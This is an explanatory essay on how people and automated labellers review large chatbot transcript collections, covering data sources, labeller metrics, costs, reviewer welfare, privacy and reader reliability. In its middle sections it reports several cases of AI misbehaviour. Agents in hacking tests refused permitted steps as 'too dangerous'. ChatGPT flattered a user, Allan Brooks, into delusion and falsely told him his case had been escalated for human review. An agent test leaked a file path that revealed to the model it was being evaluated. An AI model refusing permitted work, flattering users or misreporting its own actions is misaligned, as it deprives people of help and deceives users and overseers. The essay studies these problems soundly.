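# Human review and automated triage of large collections of chatbot transcripts

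## What is in a chatbot transcript corpus, and why read it?

A chatbot transcript is the record of one conversation with an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude. It contains what the person typed, what the system replied and any calls the system made to outside tools, such as a web search, along with their outputs. A corpus is a collection of transcripts that someone analyses together. Companies that run chatbots routinely keep such collections, and researchers, journalists and courts obtain them in other ways. Most are far too large for people to read in full, so anyone who wants to know what is in one has to combine human reading with automatic sorting.

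People who review a corpus are usually looking for a signal, such as a suicidal statement, a refusal to help, or flattery. A rubric defines that signal in writing, with examples, and both human readers and programs apply it. A labeller is any program that marks whether the signal is present, from a keyword search to a large language model (the kind of program that also produces the chatbot's replies). Its mark is called a flag. Many labellers give a score first and raise a flag only if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Triage means using labels or scores to decide what a person reads and in what order.

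### Where the transcripts come from

The largest collections belong to the companies that run the chatbots. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), on a copyright case against the maker of ChatGPT, puts the number of logs the company has preserved in the tens of billions. Outsiders mostly learn about these collections from what the companies' own researchers publish. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), at Microsoft Research, studied 812,650 conversations from 2024 between 11,905 users and Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. They could not release the conversations, and every figure they reported pools more than 200 users. Even inside a company, staff need not see the text. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system of the same name that summarised a million conversations with Claude without human reviewers reading them.

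Anyone can download WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. To build *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. They gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024, and a later release has 4.7 million conversations. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses over five months of 2023, on a website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use.

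Neither set is a fair sample of how people use chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, though Copilot is an odd basis for comparison, since simple factual lookups made up 62.4% of its tasks at the start of their study period. Much of WildChat's later traffic consists of near-identical prompts from a template, as if a program had sent them. Tamkin and colleagues saw more conversations that test a model's abilities and limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in their own logs. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats LMSYS-Chat-1M's records as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts coming early. Nearly half of that set's conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a model from 2023, so the replies are poor evidence about current chatbots.

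Users can also hand over their own histories. European data-protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people to request their data and share it, and received 138,231 conversations. These average 6.0 turns, a turn being one prompt with its reply, against 1.7 in the larger WildChat release. A group of 300 WildChat users who met the same activity requirements averaged 2.6, so heavy use does not explain the whole gap. Karnam and colleagues also point to an observer effect, since WildChat users know from the start that strangers will read what they write.

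The drawback of this depth is that hardly anyone outside the team can check the work. The team keeps the conversations on secure servers, shares them with no third party and will delete them within three years of the project's end. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) likewise withholds the full logs of its 19 donors, who together supplied 391,562 messages.

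Lawsuits can force a company to hand over its chat logs. News organisations suing OpenAI first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs and then accepted the company's offer of 20 million, as Lee recounts. OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI removes identifying details before producing the logs, and a protective order lets the plaintiffs' side and their experts read them but not the public. The plaintiffs have since asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright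 Fight* reports.

Logs of AI agents under test can be much longer than chatbot conversations. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal on its own, deciding step by step which tools to use. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and partners, uses an example corpus of only 1,247 transcripts. But in the hacking tests it describes, one attempt could run to 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), whereas an average prompt and reply in WildChat total about 740. The organisation that runs the tests holds the logs, and outsiders can read them only if it shares them.

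### What one transcript contains

A transcript is, at minimum, text with a few labels. Each record in LMSYS-Chat-1M has an identifier, the model's name, the messages, a language tag and the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels sexual, violent and similar content. A ChatGPT export has more, including the time of each message, the model that answered it and the use of tools. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes a tool named "bio", which ChatGPT uses to store, update or delete facts that may be useful in later conversations. A reply can therefore depend on something the user wrote weeks before in another conversation, and a reader who has only the one transcript may be unable to explain it.

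Moore and colleagues describe a ChatGPT export as a branching tree of messages rather than a single thread. When a user regenerates a reply, the new reply sits beside the old one as a second branch. Editing and resending an earlier message starts another branch from that point, and tool calls can add further entries. An analyst has to pick one path to get a readable transcript. Moore and colleagues started from the message the file marks as current, or from the end of the deepest branch if none was marked, and followed the parent links back to the beginning.

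Any such rule discards some data. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request, and the user regenerates the reply, gets an answer and continues from there. The path traced back from the last message includes the answer but not the refusal. An analyst who counts refusals along such paths will undercount them, especially for users who retry often.

Moore and colleagues also left out entries that the file marks as hidden from the conversation. These are mostly system messages (standing instructions to the model), tool messages and other background material. The user never sees them, yet they can influence the visible reply. If a chatbot suddenly turns effusive, someone reading only the visible text may not be able to tell whether the model drifted into that tone or followed an instruction.

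For WildChat, by contrast, the researchers had to assemble the conversations themselves. The service recorded 2,713,695 separate turns, each with the earlier conversation attached. Zhao and colleagues linked the turns by matching that earlier text, the IP address and browser details, and relaxed the address match where necessary because some users' addresses changed mid-conversation. This produced 1,054,528 conversations, of which they held back 14,743 for a separate benchmark. The matching rule therefore partly determines what counts as one conversation in WildChat.

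Agent logs hold more than chat transcripts, so reviewers can overlook more. They can include the model's written reasoning, the commands it ran, the output and error messages that came back, file operations, network requests and the task score. Dubois and colleagues describe a case from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that error messages had exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Someone who read only the agent's side of the log could easily have missed this leak.

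### Three purposes

People read transcripts for at least three purposes, and a mistake that ruins the work for one may be harmless for another.

A company may want to find individual cases that need action, such as a user who is talking about suicide. Missing such a case is worse than raising a false flag, because a false flag only takes up a few minutes of a reader's time, as long as a person checks the conversation before anyone acts on it.

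Estimating how common something is has different requirements. Any single conversation matters little, but the sample must resemble the population in question, and errors must not push the total up or down by an unknown amount. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the news organisations wanted ChatGPT's outputs partly so that experts could analyse how often it invented material and attributed it to them. A search for the plaintiffs' names might well have turned up the worst examples, but calculating a rate over all conversations also requires a count of those where this did not happen. Judge Wang refused the search for a legal reason, that logs without the plaintiffs' text bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, but the refusal also kept in the conversations needed to calculate a rate.

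A rate can also depend heavily on the labeller. Zhao and colleagues ran two programs over the user messages in WildChat to find toxic content, which was mostly sexual. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged 8.12% of the messages and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool had missed many toxic messages that the other caught.

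The third purpose is to discover patterns that nobody specified, which Tamkin and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". Dubois and colleagues found one when their agents scored unexpectedly low on the hacking tests. They read some of the failures and saw agents declining key steps as "too dangerous", which nobody had set out to measure. A method can miss nine instances out of ten and still serve this purpose if somebody notices the tenth, and a false lead does little damage if someone checks it before building on it. A labeller with a fixed rubric is of limited use because it finds only what the rubric describes. Once the pattern has a name, measuring how common it is has the same requirements as any other estimate.

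### Measuring a labeller

An invented example makes these differences exact. Take 1,000 conversations, of which 10 contain a suicidal statement, and a labeller that flags 40.

| | Signal present | Signal absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The columns depend on reference labels, which are the human judgements that an analyst scores a labeller against. These labels can be wrong, but we assume for now that they are right.

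Prevalence is the share of all items that contain the signal, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of items with the signal that the labeller flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain the signal, here 8 of 40, or 20%. Specificity is the share of items without the signal that the labeller does not flag, here 958 of 990, or 96.8%.

Accuracy, the share of all items that the labeller gets right, is the most familiar measure, but it is close to useless for rare signals. The labeller above is right about 8 + 958 = 966 of the 1,000 conversations, an accuracy of 96.6%. A program that never flags anything would be wrong about the 10 conversations with a suicidal statement and right about the other 990. Its accuracy would be 99%, higher than the labeller's, even though it would find none of the suicidal statements. Its recall would be 0%, its specificity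 100%, and its precision undefined, because there would be no flagged items to divide by.

Kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would give. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The labeller flags 4% of conversations and the reference labels mark 1%. If the two were independent, they would agree on a "yes" in 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 of cases and on a "no" in 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.9504, so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.9508. Observed agreement is 0.966, so kappa is (0.966 − 0.9508) / (1 − 0.9508), or about 0.31. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The program that never flags gets 0 because its observed and chance agreement are both 0.99. Analysts also use this formula to compare two human readers.

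How useful the labeller in the table is depends on the purpose. It helps a lot in finding people at risk, since a reader who opens the 40 flagged conversations instead of all 1,000 finds 8 of the 10. It is bad for estimating prevalence, because it flags 4% of conversations, four times the true figure. A second labeller might flag 10 conversations and be right about 5 of them. Its count would match the true prevalence by luck, but it would miss half of the people at risk.

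A labeller's precision also depends on how common the signal is. If prevalence rises from 1% to 10% while recall and specificity stay the same, 100 of every 1,000 conversations contain the signal. The labeller flags 80 of them, along with about 29 of the other 900, so its precision rises from 20% to about 73%. Researchers often test labellers on enriched samples, which deliberately over-represent suspected positives so that there are enough to judge. Precision measured on such a sample can be far higher than the same labeller's precision on the full corpus.

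## What does it cost to have people read conversations?

Reading even one user's conversations can take a lot of time. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks later shared his transcripts with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who described them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). The transcripts contain more than a million words, more than all seven Harry Potter novels combined.

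*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average silent reading rate of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. At that rate, a million words take about 70 hours to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of roughly 56 to 95 hours. These rates are for ordinary reading, so reviewers who also have to apply a rubric, take notes and recheck earlier messages will need longer, as will those reading in a second language.

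Reading faster doesn't help much. Brysbaert cites an earlier review which concluded that people cannot read more than 1,000 words a minute without losing much of the meaning. Another researcher he discusses put the speed of scanning a text for particular words at 650 words a minute. At that speed, scanning Brooks's transcripts would take 26 hours, while a keyword search would do the same job in seconds.

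### What the hours bought

Once Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, and a few hours later it said that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". Adler found that these claims were false. ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether any automatic flags exist.

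Adler could not have settled that from the transcript alone. He had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew how its systems operated, but ChatGPT was so insistent that he wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he wrote to OpenAI to ask, and the company confirmed that it had not. A reader without his background might have believed the chatbot or taken far longer to find out. The 70 hours do not include time for such checks.

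Adler also went through Brooks's emails with OpenAI's support team. Brooks reported severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, Support explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He objected, and received a general message about chatbots making things up. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and got no further. Adler acknowledges that the team receives an enormous volume of questions and that many of its staff are not equipped for users in crisis. But nobody seems to have grasped these messages even though a user had sent them to the company himself, labelled as urgent, so paying people to read messages does not guarantee that they will notice a problem.

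Adler then ran labellers over the same conversation. OpenAI had published these labellers in connection with its joint research with MIT on how human-like chatbots may affect their users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that research. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the labellers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's uniqueness. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) gives a looser figure of over 80%, which also covers over-validation. TechCrunch reports that the percentages come from a sample of 200 messages. If Adler drew the sample at random, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

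That is precise enough to show that the labellers flagged most of what ChatGPT wrote to Brooks, but it is less clear how much the flags mean. The percentages don't measure how many of the flagged messages a careful human would also have marked. Interpreting them also requires the rate for ordinary conversations. A rate of 85% for "unwavering agreement" is much less alarming if the labeller also finds it in 50% of cooking advice than if it finds it in 5%.

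Reading and labelling found different things. A labeller for agreement or flattery would have missed the false promise of a human review, because its rubric does not mention such promises. A person reading for 70 hours would certainly notice that ChatGPT often agreed with Brooks, but could hardly tell whether it did so in 60% or 90% of its messages.

The labellers could also have run during the conversation. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the means to detect the over-validation, but that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore says more cautiously that OpenAI either was not using these labellers or had not said that it was. Adler's test supports the narrower claim that flags would have appeared if someone had looked for them. OpenAI replied that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot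 responds to people in distress.

### The price of a reader

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, gave the public some information about what OpenAI pays for human reading. It reported that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read a stream of real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Cox based the report on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

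The contractors work to improve ChatGPT's replies. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that for each conversation they summarise what the user wanted, then criticise several versions of the reply and rate them from one to seven. They look for flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis and claims of human experience. ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found some information, but not that it knows how something feels.

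Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* explains that Project Lily reviewers do not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, and that a separate operation checks for users who may be about to hurt someone. A reviewer could therefore give a reply a high mark for tone even if its mathematics was nonsense. In a case like Brooks's, the reviewer's task includes judging the flattery but might not include checking the false discovery.

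One reviewer said the job pays more than $50 an hour and called the work "very rote". The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the same investigation, adds that this reviewer lives in North America and that the rate is well above the average for similar moderation work. This is one person's wage and may not be typical, but it is a usable basis for a calculation.

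Suppose a reader spends m minutes on each conversation and earns w dollars an hour, and that k people read each of N conversations. The wage bill is

cost = N × k × (m / 60) × w

Having one person read each of 100,000 conversations, at five minutes per conversation and $50 an hour, would cost about $417,000. The table applies the same assumptions to two collections from the previous section, counting each of the court's logs as one conversation and a working year as 2,000 hours.

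| Corpus | Conversations | Reading hours | Wages | Full-time readers for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100,000 | 8,333 | $417,000 | 4 |
| WildChat, first release | 1,039,785 | 86,649 | $4.3 million | 43 |
| Logs in the OpenAI copyright case | 20,000,000 | 1,666,667 | $83 million | 833 |

The assumed five minutes per conversation is probably too low. A prompt and its reply in WildChat average about 740 tokens, or some 555 words at the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token. Conversations in WildChat's first release average about 2.5 turns, so reading one takes about six minutes, not counting the time to make a decision about it. The conversations that ChatGPT users donated to Karnam and colleagues average 6.0 turns. If those turns are as long as WildChat's, reading each conversation takes 14 minutes, and the cost for 100,000 conversations rises to nearly $1.2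 million.

Readers often disagree, so a careful project pays at least two people to read the same conversations, either all of them or a share. Having two people read every conversation doubles the wages. Recruiters, supervisors and training add to the cost. For comparison, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost tens of dollars.

Changes to the rubric are a less obvious expense. The reviewer cited by Tom's Hardware complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Some change is hard to avoid, since people find gaps in a rubric by using it. But if the definition of flattery changes after the first 50,000 conversations, the earlier and later labels measure different things. Someone then has to reread the first half, for another $208,000, or give up comparing the halves. Contradictory guidelines are arguably worse, because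 two readers can both follow them and still give different answers, and extra reading doesn't fix that.

For rare signals, the cost per case found is more informative. In the previous section's example, 10 of 1,000 conversations contained a suicidal statement. On the same assumptions, reading all 1,000 costs about $4,170, or $417 per case even if the reader misses none. Reading only the 40 conversations that the labeller flagged costs about $167 and finds 8 of the 10 cases, at about $21 each. If only one conversation in 10,000 contained the signal, finding a case by reading at random would cost nearly $42,000 on average.

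Even hundreds of contractors could read only a small share of ChatGPT conversations. If 500 contractors worked full time and each got through 12 conversations an hour, they would read 12 million a year. That rate is generous, since they also write summaries and rate several replies. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so the contractors would read about one conversation a year for every 75 users.

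### Harm to the readers

Transcripts can be unpleasant to read, or much worse. Adler, a specialist who chose to read Brooks's transcripts, calls the exchange about the false escalation one of their most painful parts. People who review transcripts for a living have less choice about reading such material.

In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that the outsourcing firm Sama had paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label text for OpenAI. The passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture, and the labels helped train a program to detect such material. All four workers he interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. They were entitled to counselling but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Sama replied that staff could see licensed therapists at any time. The interviews show that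 text alone can cause this kind of harm, but four are too few to establish how common it was.

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American content moderators that the work had damaged their mental health. That is about $4,600 for each of the roughly 11,250 people covered, before legal fees. Lawyers negotiated the amount, so it is a poor measure of illness. Moderators also see pictures and video, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost for people who read chats.

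Automatic sorting concentrates this harm on the people who read the labeller's flags. It reduces the number of conversations containing suicidal statements that anyone has to read from 10 to 8 per 1,000, but those people encounter such statements much more often. At five minutes each, a reader gets through 96 conversations in an eight-hour day. About one of these contains a suicidal statement if they are drawn at random from the corpus in our example, compared with about 19 if they are all flagged.

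A manager can reduce the number of flagged conversations each reader sees per day by mixing in unflagged ones. If half are unflagged, the daily number falls to about 10, and the flagged queue takes twice as long to clear. The delay is tolerable in a research project but much harder to accept when the queue consists of people who may be in immediate danger. The only way to limit readers' exposure without this delay is to hire more of them, which increases wage costs.

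### What the readers see

Human review can also expose private information about the people in the transcripts. Project Lily's reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the text through Privacy Filter, which removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifying details and "content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations.

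A program can recognise a phone number by its form, but a sentence such as "I'm the only vet in the village and my husband has just been arrested" would identify its writer to any neighbour without containing a name, number or address. Such details are harder for the program to detect in short conversations, which provide less context.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's "memories" above each prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Reviewers need this summary to judge replies that draw on those memories. But it also works against the filter, because a town, a profession and an illness together can identify somebody when none of them would alone.

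Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those working on projects to personalise its AI may see some of it. Anthropic also has people review conversations to improve its models, using those from users who have switched on the relevant setting and removing account identifiers first.

Cox quotes someone who works with the prompts and doubts that users imagine a contractor analysing their chats. In some of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents secret. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells people that humans may read their chats, the company did not answer. After publication, OpenAI pointed to a help page that states people may review content to "improve model performance".

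Tom's Hardware found that this notice is at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice in some sense, but it is debatable whether a help page that few people will open counts as telling them. The setting that lets OpenAI use chats for improvement is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro users, and off for business and educational customers. Switching it off does not withdraw conversations already collected, and deleting a chat may not remove a copy already in a dataset.

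In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation must tell people who may receive their data when it collects that data. This duty depends on the organisation's own position, so it applies even if the recipient could not identify anybody. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. It had not told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments.

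Constantin applies this to Project Lily and argues that OpenAI cannot excuse a failure to inform Europeans by pointing out that its contractors see no usernames, because OpenAI itself knows whose conversations they are. That seems right. The case arose under the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but the duty to inform is much the same in the GDPR. However, the judgment does not settle whether OpenAI's existing notices are good enough. The notice for Europeans is a separate version of the privacy policy, to which OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) refers them. Italy's regulator had already fined OpenAI €15 million in an earlier case, €9 million of it for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis.

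### Does automated analysis spare privacy?

One answer to these problems is to have programs read the conversations, as Anthropic does with Clio. The argument is that embarrassment, gossip and blackmail all require a person who knows the secret, and a program can count conversations about divorce without any person learning what they say. If a company is going to study its users' chats anyway, it is better that no stranger reads them.

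The objection is that automated analysis is still surveillance, and perhaps more of it. Having people read 20 million conversations would cost $83 million, and that expense protects most users by default. Once analysing 100,000 conversations costs only tens of dollars, a company can analyse every conversation and do it again next month with a different question. Users who know this may also hold back, whether or not a human reads what they write.

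Tamkin and colleagues concede that someone could use a system like Clio for inappropriate monitoring, and that some users may find it invasive. They respond with strict limits on access, keeping as little data as possible, and explaining publicly what the system does. These measures are reasonable, but the first two depend on the company keeping its word, and outsiders who cannot see the corpus have little way to check.

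Much of the disagreement comes from comparing automation with different alternatives. If the alternative is for people to read all 1,000 conversations in our example, the labeller is a clear gain for privacy, because a reader opens only 40. If the realistic alternative is that people read a random 40 and nobody examines the rest, the number of conversations opened is the same. But with the labeller, a program also searches the other 960 for signs of suicidal thoughts, and the 40 people whose chats a stranger reads are selected because of something they wrote or, in 32 cases, because of the labeller's mistake.

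The privacy argument is therefore strongest when the goal is to count conversations or discover patterns, since the analyst may never need to know who wrote anything. It is weaker when the goal is to find someone at risk, because the program has to flag a particular conversation and a person has to open it before anyone acts. A company can defend that intrusion with a good reason other than privacy, which is that it may save a life.

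## How reliable are human readers?

The cost estimates in the previous section assume that a reader who opens a conversation with a suicidal statement will notice it and label it correctly. Readers do this less reliably than one might expect, sometimes because the rubric is unclear about what counts, sometimes because they lack the context to judge, and sometimes because the signal is so rare that they search less carefully. Hiring more readers fixes only some of these errors.

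### An unclear definition

Hicke and Tomlinson wanted to know how often chatbots complete their users' tasks. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each conversation "completed", "partially completed" or "not completed". To check its labels, they each labelled 300 WildChat conversations without seeing the model's labels, and could skip any not in English. The table compares their answers on the 254 conversations that both labelled, with the researchers shown as A and B.

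| | B: not completed | B: partially completed | B: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: not completed | 15 | 7 | 51 |
| A: partially completed | 1 | 12 | 30 |
| A: completed | 1 | 7 | 130 |

Readers A and B gave the same answer for 15 + 12 + 130 = 157 conversations, or 62%. Much of that agreement could be chance, because A chose "completed" for 54% of the conversations and B for 83%. Two people labelling at random, but choosing each label as often as A and B did, would agree about 49% of the time, so kappa is only (0.62 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.25.

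In more than half of the 97 disagreements, A chose "not completed" and B chose "completed". Most of these conversations had no concrete task. For example, a user types "Hi" and the chatbot asks how it can help. One can argue that the chatbot completed nothing, because there was no task, or that it did everything the user asked. The instructions for the model were to give the user's main task and how far the chatbot got with it, and they didn't cover conversations without a task.

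A fourth label for conversations without a task would probably have helped A and B agree. If it had resolved all 51 of these disagreements, agreement would have risen to 82%. Reading more carefully would not have helped, because both readers could already see everything in a two-line exchange.

### From 39% to 81% agreement

The model agreed with A on 52% of the conversations in the sample and with B on 39%. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that across WildChat it would agree with A on 72% and with B on 81%. The two calculations use the same labels and differ only in the assumed mix of conversations.

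The model labels most WildChat conversations "completed", so a random sample of 300 would have contained few with the other labels. The researchers therefore drew an enriched sample, with equal numbers from each label. How often they agreed with the model depended heavily on the label it had assigned.

| Model's label | A agreed | B agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Not completed | 55 of 93 (59%) | 13 of 98 (13%) |
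| Partially completed | 20 of 87 (23%) | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| Completed | 60 of 78 (77%) | 79 of 83 (95%) |

Agreement for the whole corpus can be estimated by averaging the rows, weighted by how common each label is. The published estimates fit a corpus in which the model labels about 82% of conversations "completed", 13% "not completed" and 5% "partially completed". For B, that gives 0.82 × 95% + 0.13 × 13% + 0.05 × 16%, or about 81%.

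This is a fair estimate of how often B would agree with the model about an ordinary conversation, but poor evidence that the model can recognise a failed task. On the same assumptions, a program that labelled every conversation "completed" would agree with B on about 92% of the corpus, which is more often than the model would. It would agree with A on about 70%, nearly the same as the model's rate.

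The check also showed Hicke and Tomlinson that, apart from plain errors, the model was mostly detecting whether the user had a concrete task that anyone could complete. This affects one of their main results, that more active Copilot users appeared to complete more tasks, often with the widest gap for complex ones. The chatbot may have served these users better, or they may just have stated their requests more concretely. Hicke and Tomlinson accept this and treat completion as a proxy for concreteness. They might have missed the problem if they had looked only at the 81%.

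### Experts disagree too

Trained professionals also disagree with one another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies in conversations about psychosis, suicide, emotional reliance on AI and similar subjects. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable 71–77% of the time, which the company calls "fair".

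Those percentages could reflect moderate agreement beyond chance or very little, depending on how often the clinicians chose each answer. If each called half of the replies undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each called a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

These clinicians judged what the chatbot should have said. They might agree more often, or less often, on whether a user is at risk. People can recognise the same danger and still differ on whether the best reply should start by giving a crisis line or by asking what happened.

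OpenAI used the ratings to compare models, and reports that the clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from its new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. If the same clinicians rated both models, their disagreement affects this comparison less than it affects the absolute share of undesired replies, because a strict clinician is strict with both models. The absolute share could change considerably with a different panel.

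Readers are also likely to disagree most on borderline cases. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* found more agreement on the most and least severe kinds of content than on those in between. A test of only obvious cases will therefore overstate how reliable readers are.

### Missing context

A reader can apply a clear rubric correctly and still misjudge a message because the relevant evidence is in other messages or earlier conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of self-harm or violence risk can be spread across several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. Suppose a user asks which of the city's bridges are open to pedestrians at night. A reader who sees only this message will probably judge it harmless, but one who sees that an hour earlier the user wrote about losing all hope will be alarmed. A reader who can also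 see last week's conversations might learn that the user is a novelist and that the hopeless passage was a draft.

Two readers who see only one message from a conversation may agree perfectly and both be wrong, so high agreement does not rule out errors caused by missing context. The remedy is to show readers more of the conversation, but this takes longer to read and exposes more of the user's private life.

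Readers also overlook evidence in the text. For *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a team read machine-learning papers in full to record whether each paper reported where its human-labelled data came from. Most disagreements arose because one reader had seen a passage that others had missed. Once someone pointed it out, the others usually changed their answer. The remaining disagreements often came from ambiguous papers or a rubric that needed revision.

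The team contrasts this with labelling short items such as social media posts, where people usually see the same information and judge it differently. Long transcripts are more like research papers, where readers may disagree because some of them missed a passage. Majority voting is a bad way to settle such cases, because two readers who missed a passage will outvote the one who found it. It is better to have readers quote the passage behind each positive label so that the others can look at it.

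### Lapses of attention when the target is rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for road hazards. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

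The effect seems to have at least two causes. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people become less willing to say that a target is present, so they make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there, after looking at fewer objects. The first change is partly reasonable, because if only 2% of bags contain a weapon, an ambiguous shape is probably harmless. But being less willing to report a target is a poor policy when a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

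Having several people review each item and taking a majority vote can increase the number of rare items missed. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this with data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Taking a majority vote of three, five or seven students increased the share missed.

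The arithmetic explains why. If each reader has the same probability p of catching a target, and they err independently, a majority of three catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three readers work independently and each catches the target with probability p, a majority of them will catch it with probability 0.648 when p = 0.6, but only 0.352 when p = 0.4. Majority voting therefore improves on a single reader in the first case and does worse in the second. If one reader's flag were enough, three readers with p = 0.4 would catch the target 78% of the time, since the chance that all three miss it is 0.6³, or 22%, but they would also raise more false alarms.

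Most of this research uses pictures, which people judge in seconds. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock used email. Participants handled 300 messages as if in a clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were cyberattacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the messages. However, Kaspersky, a security company, points out that the participants were 33 students. In the 1% condition, each participant received three attacks, so a few decisions could have changed the result a lot.

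I would therefore not use these miss rates as estimates for transcripts. A suicidal statement can be explicit, unlike an abnormal cell, and reading for several minutes is different from glancing at an image. Still, it is reasonable to guess that transcript reviewers also miss a larger share of signals when those signals are rare. Many are far rarer than the targets in the experiments. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

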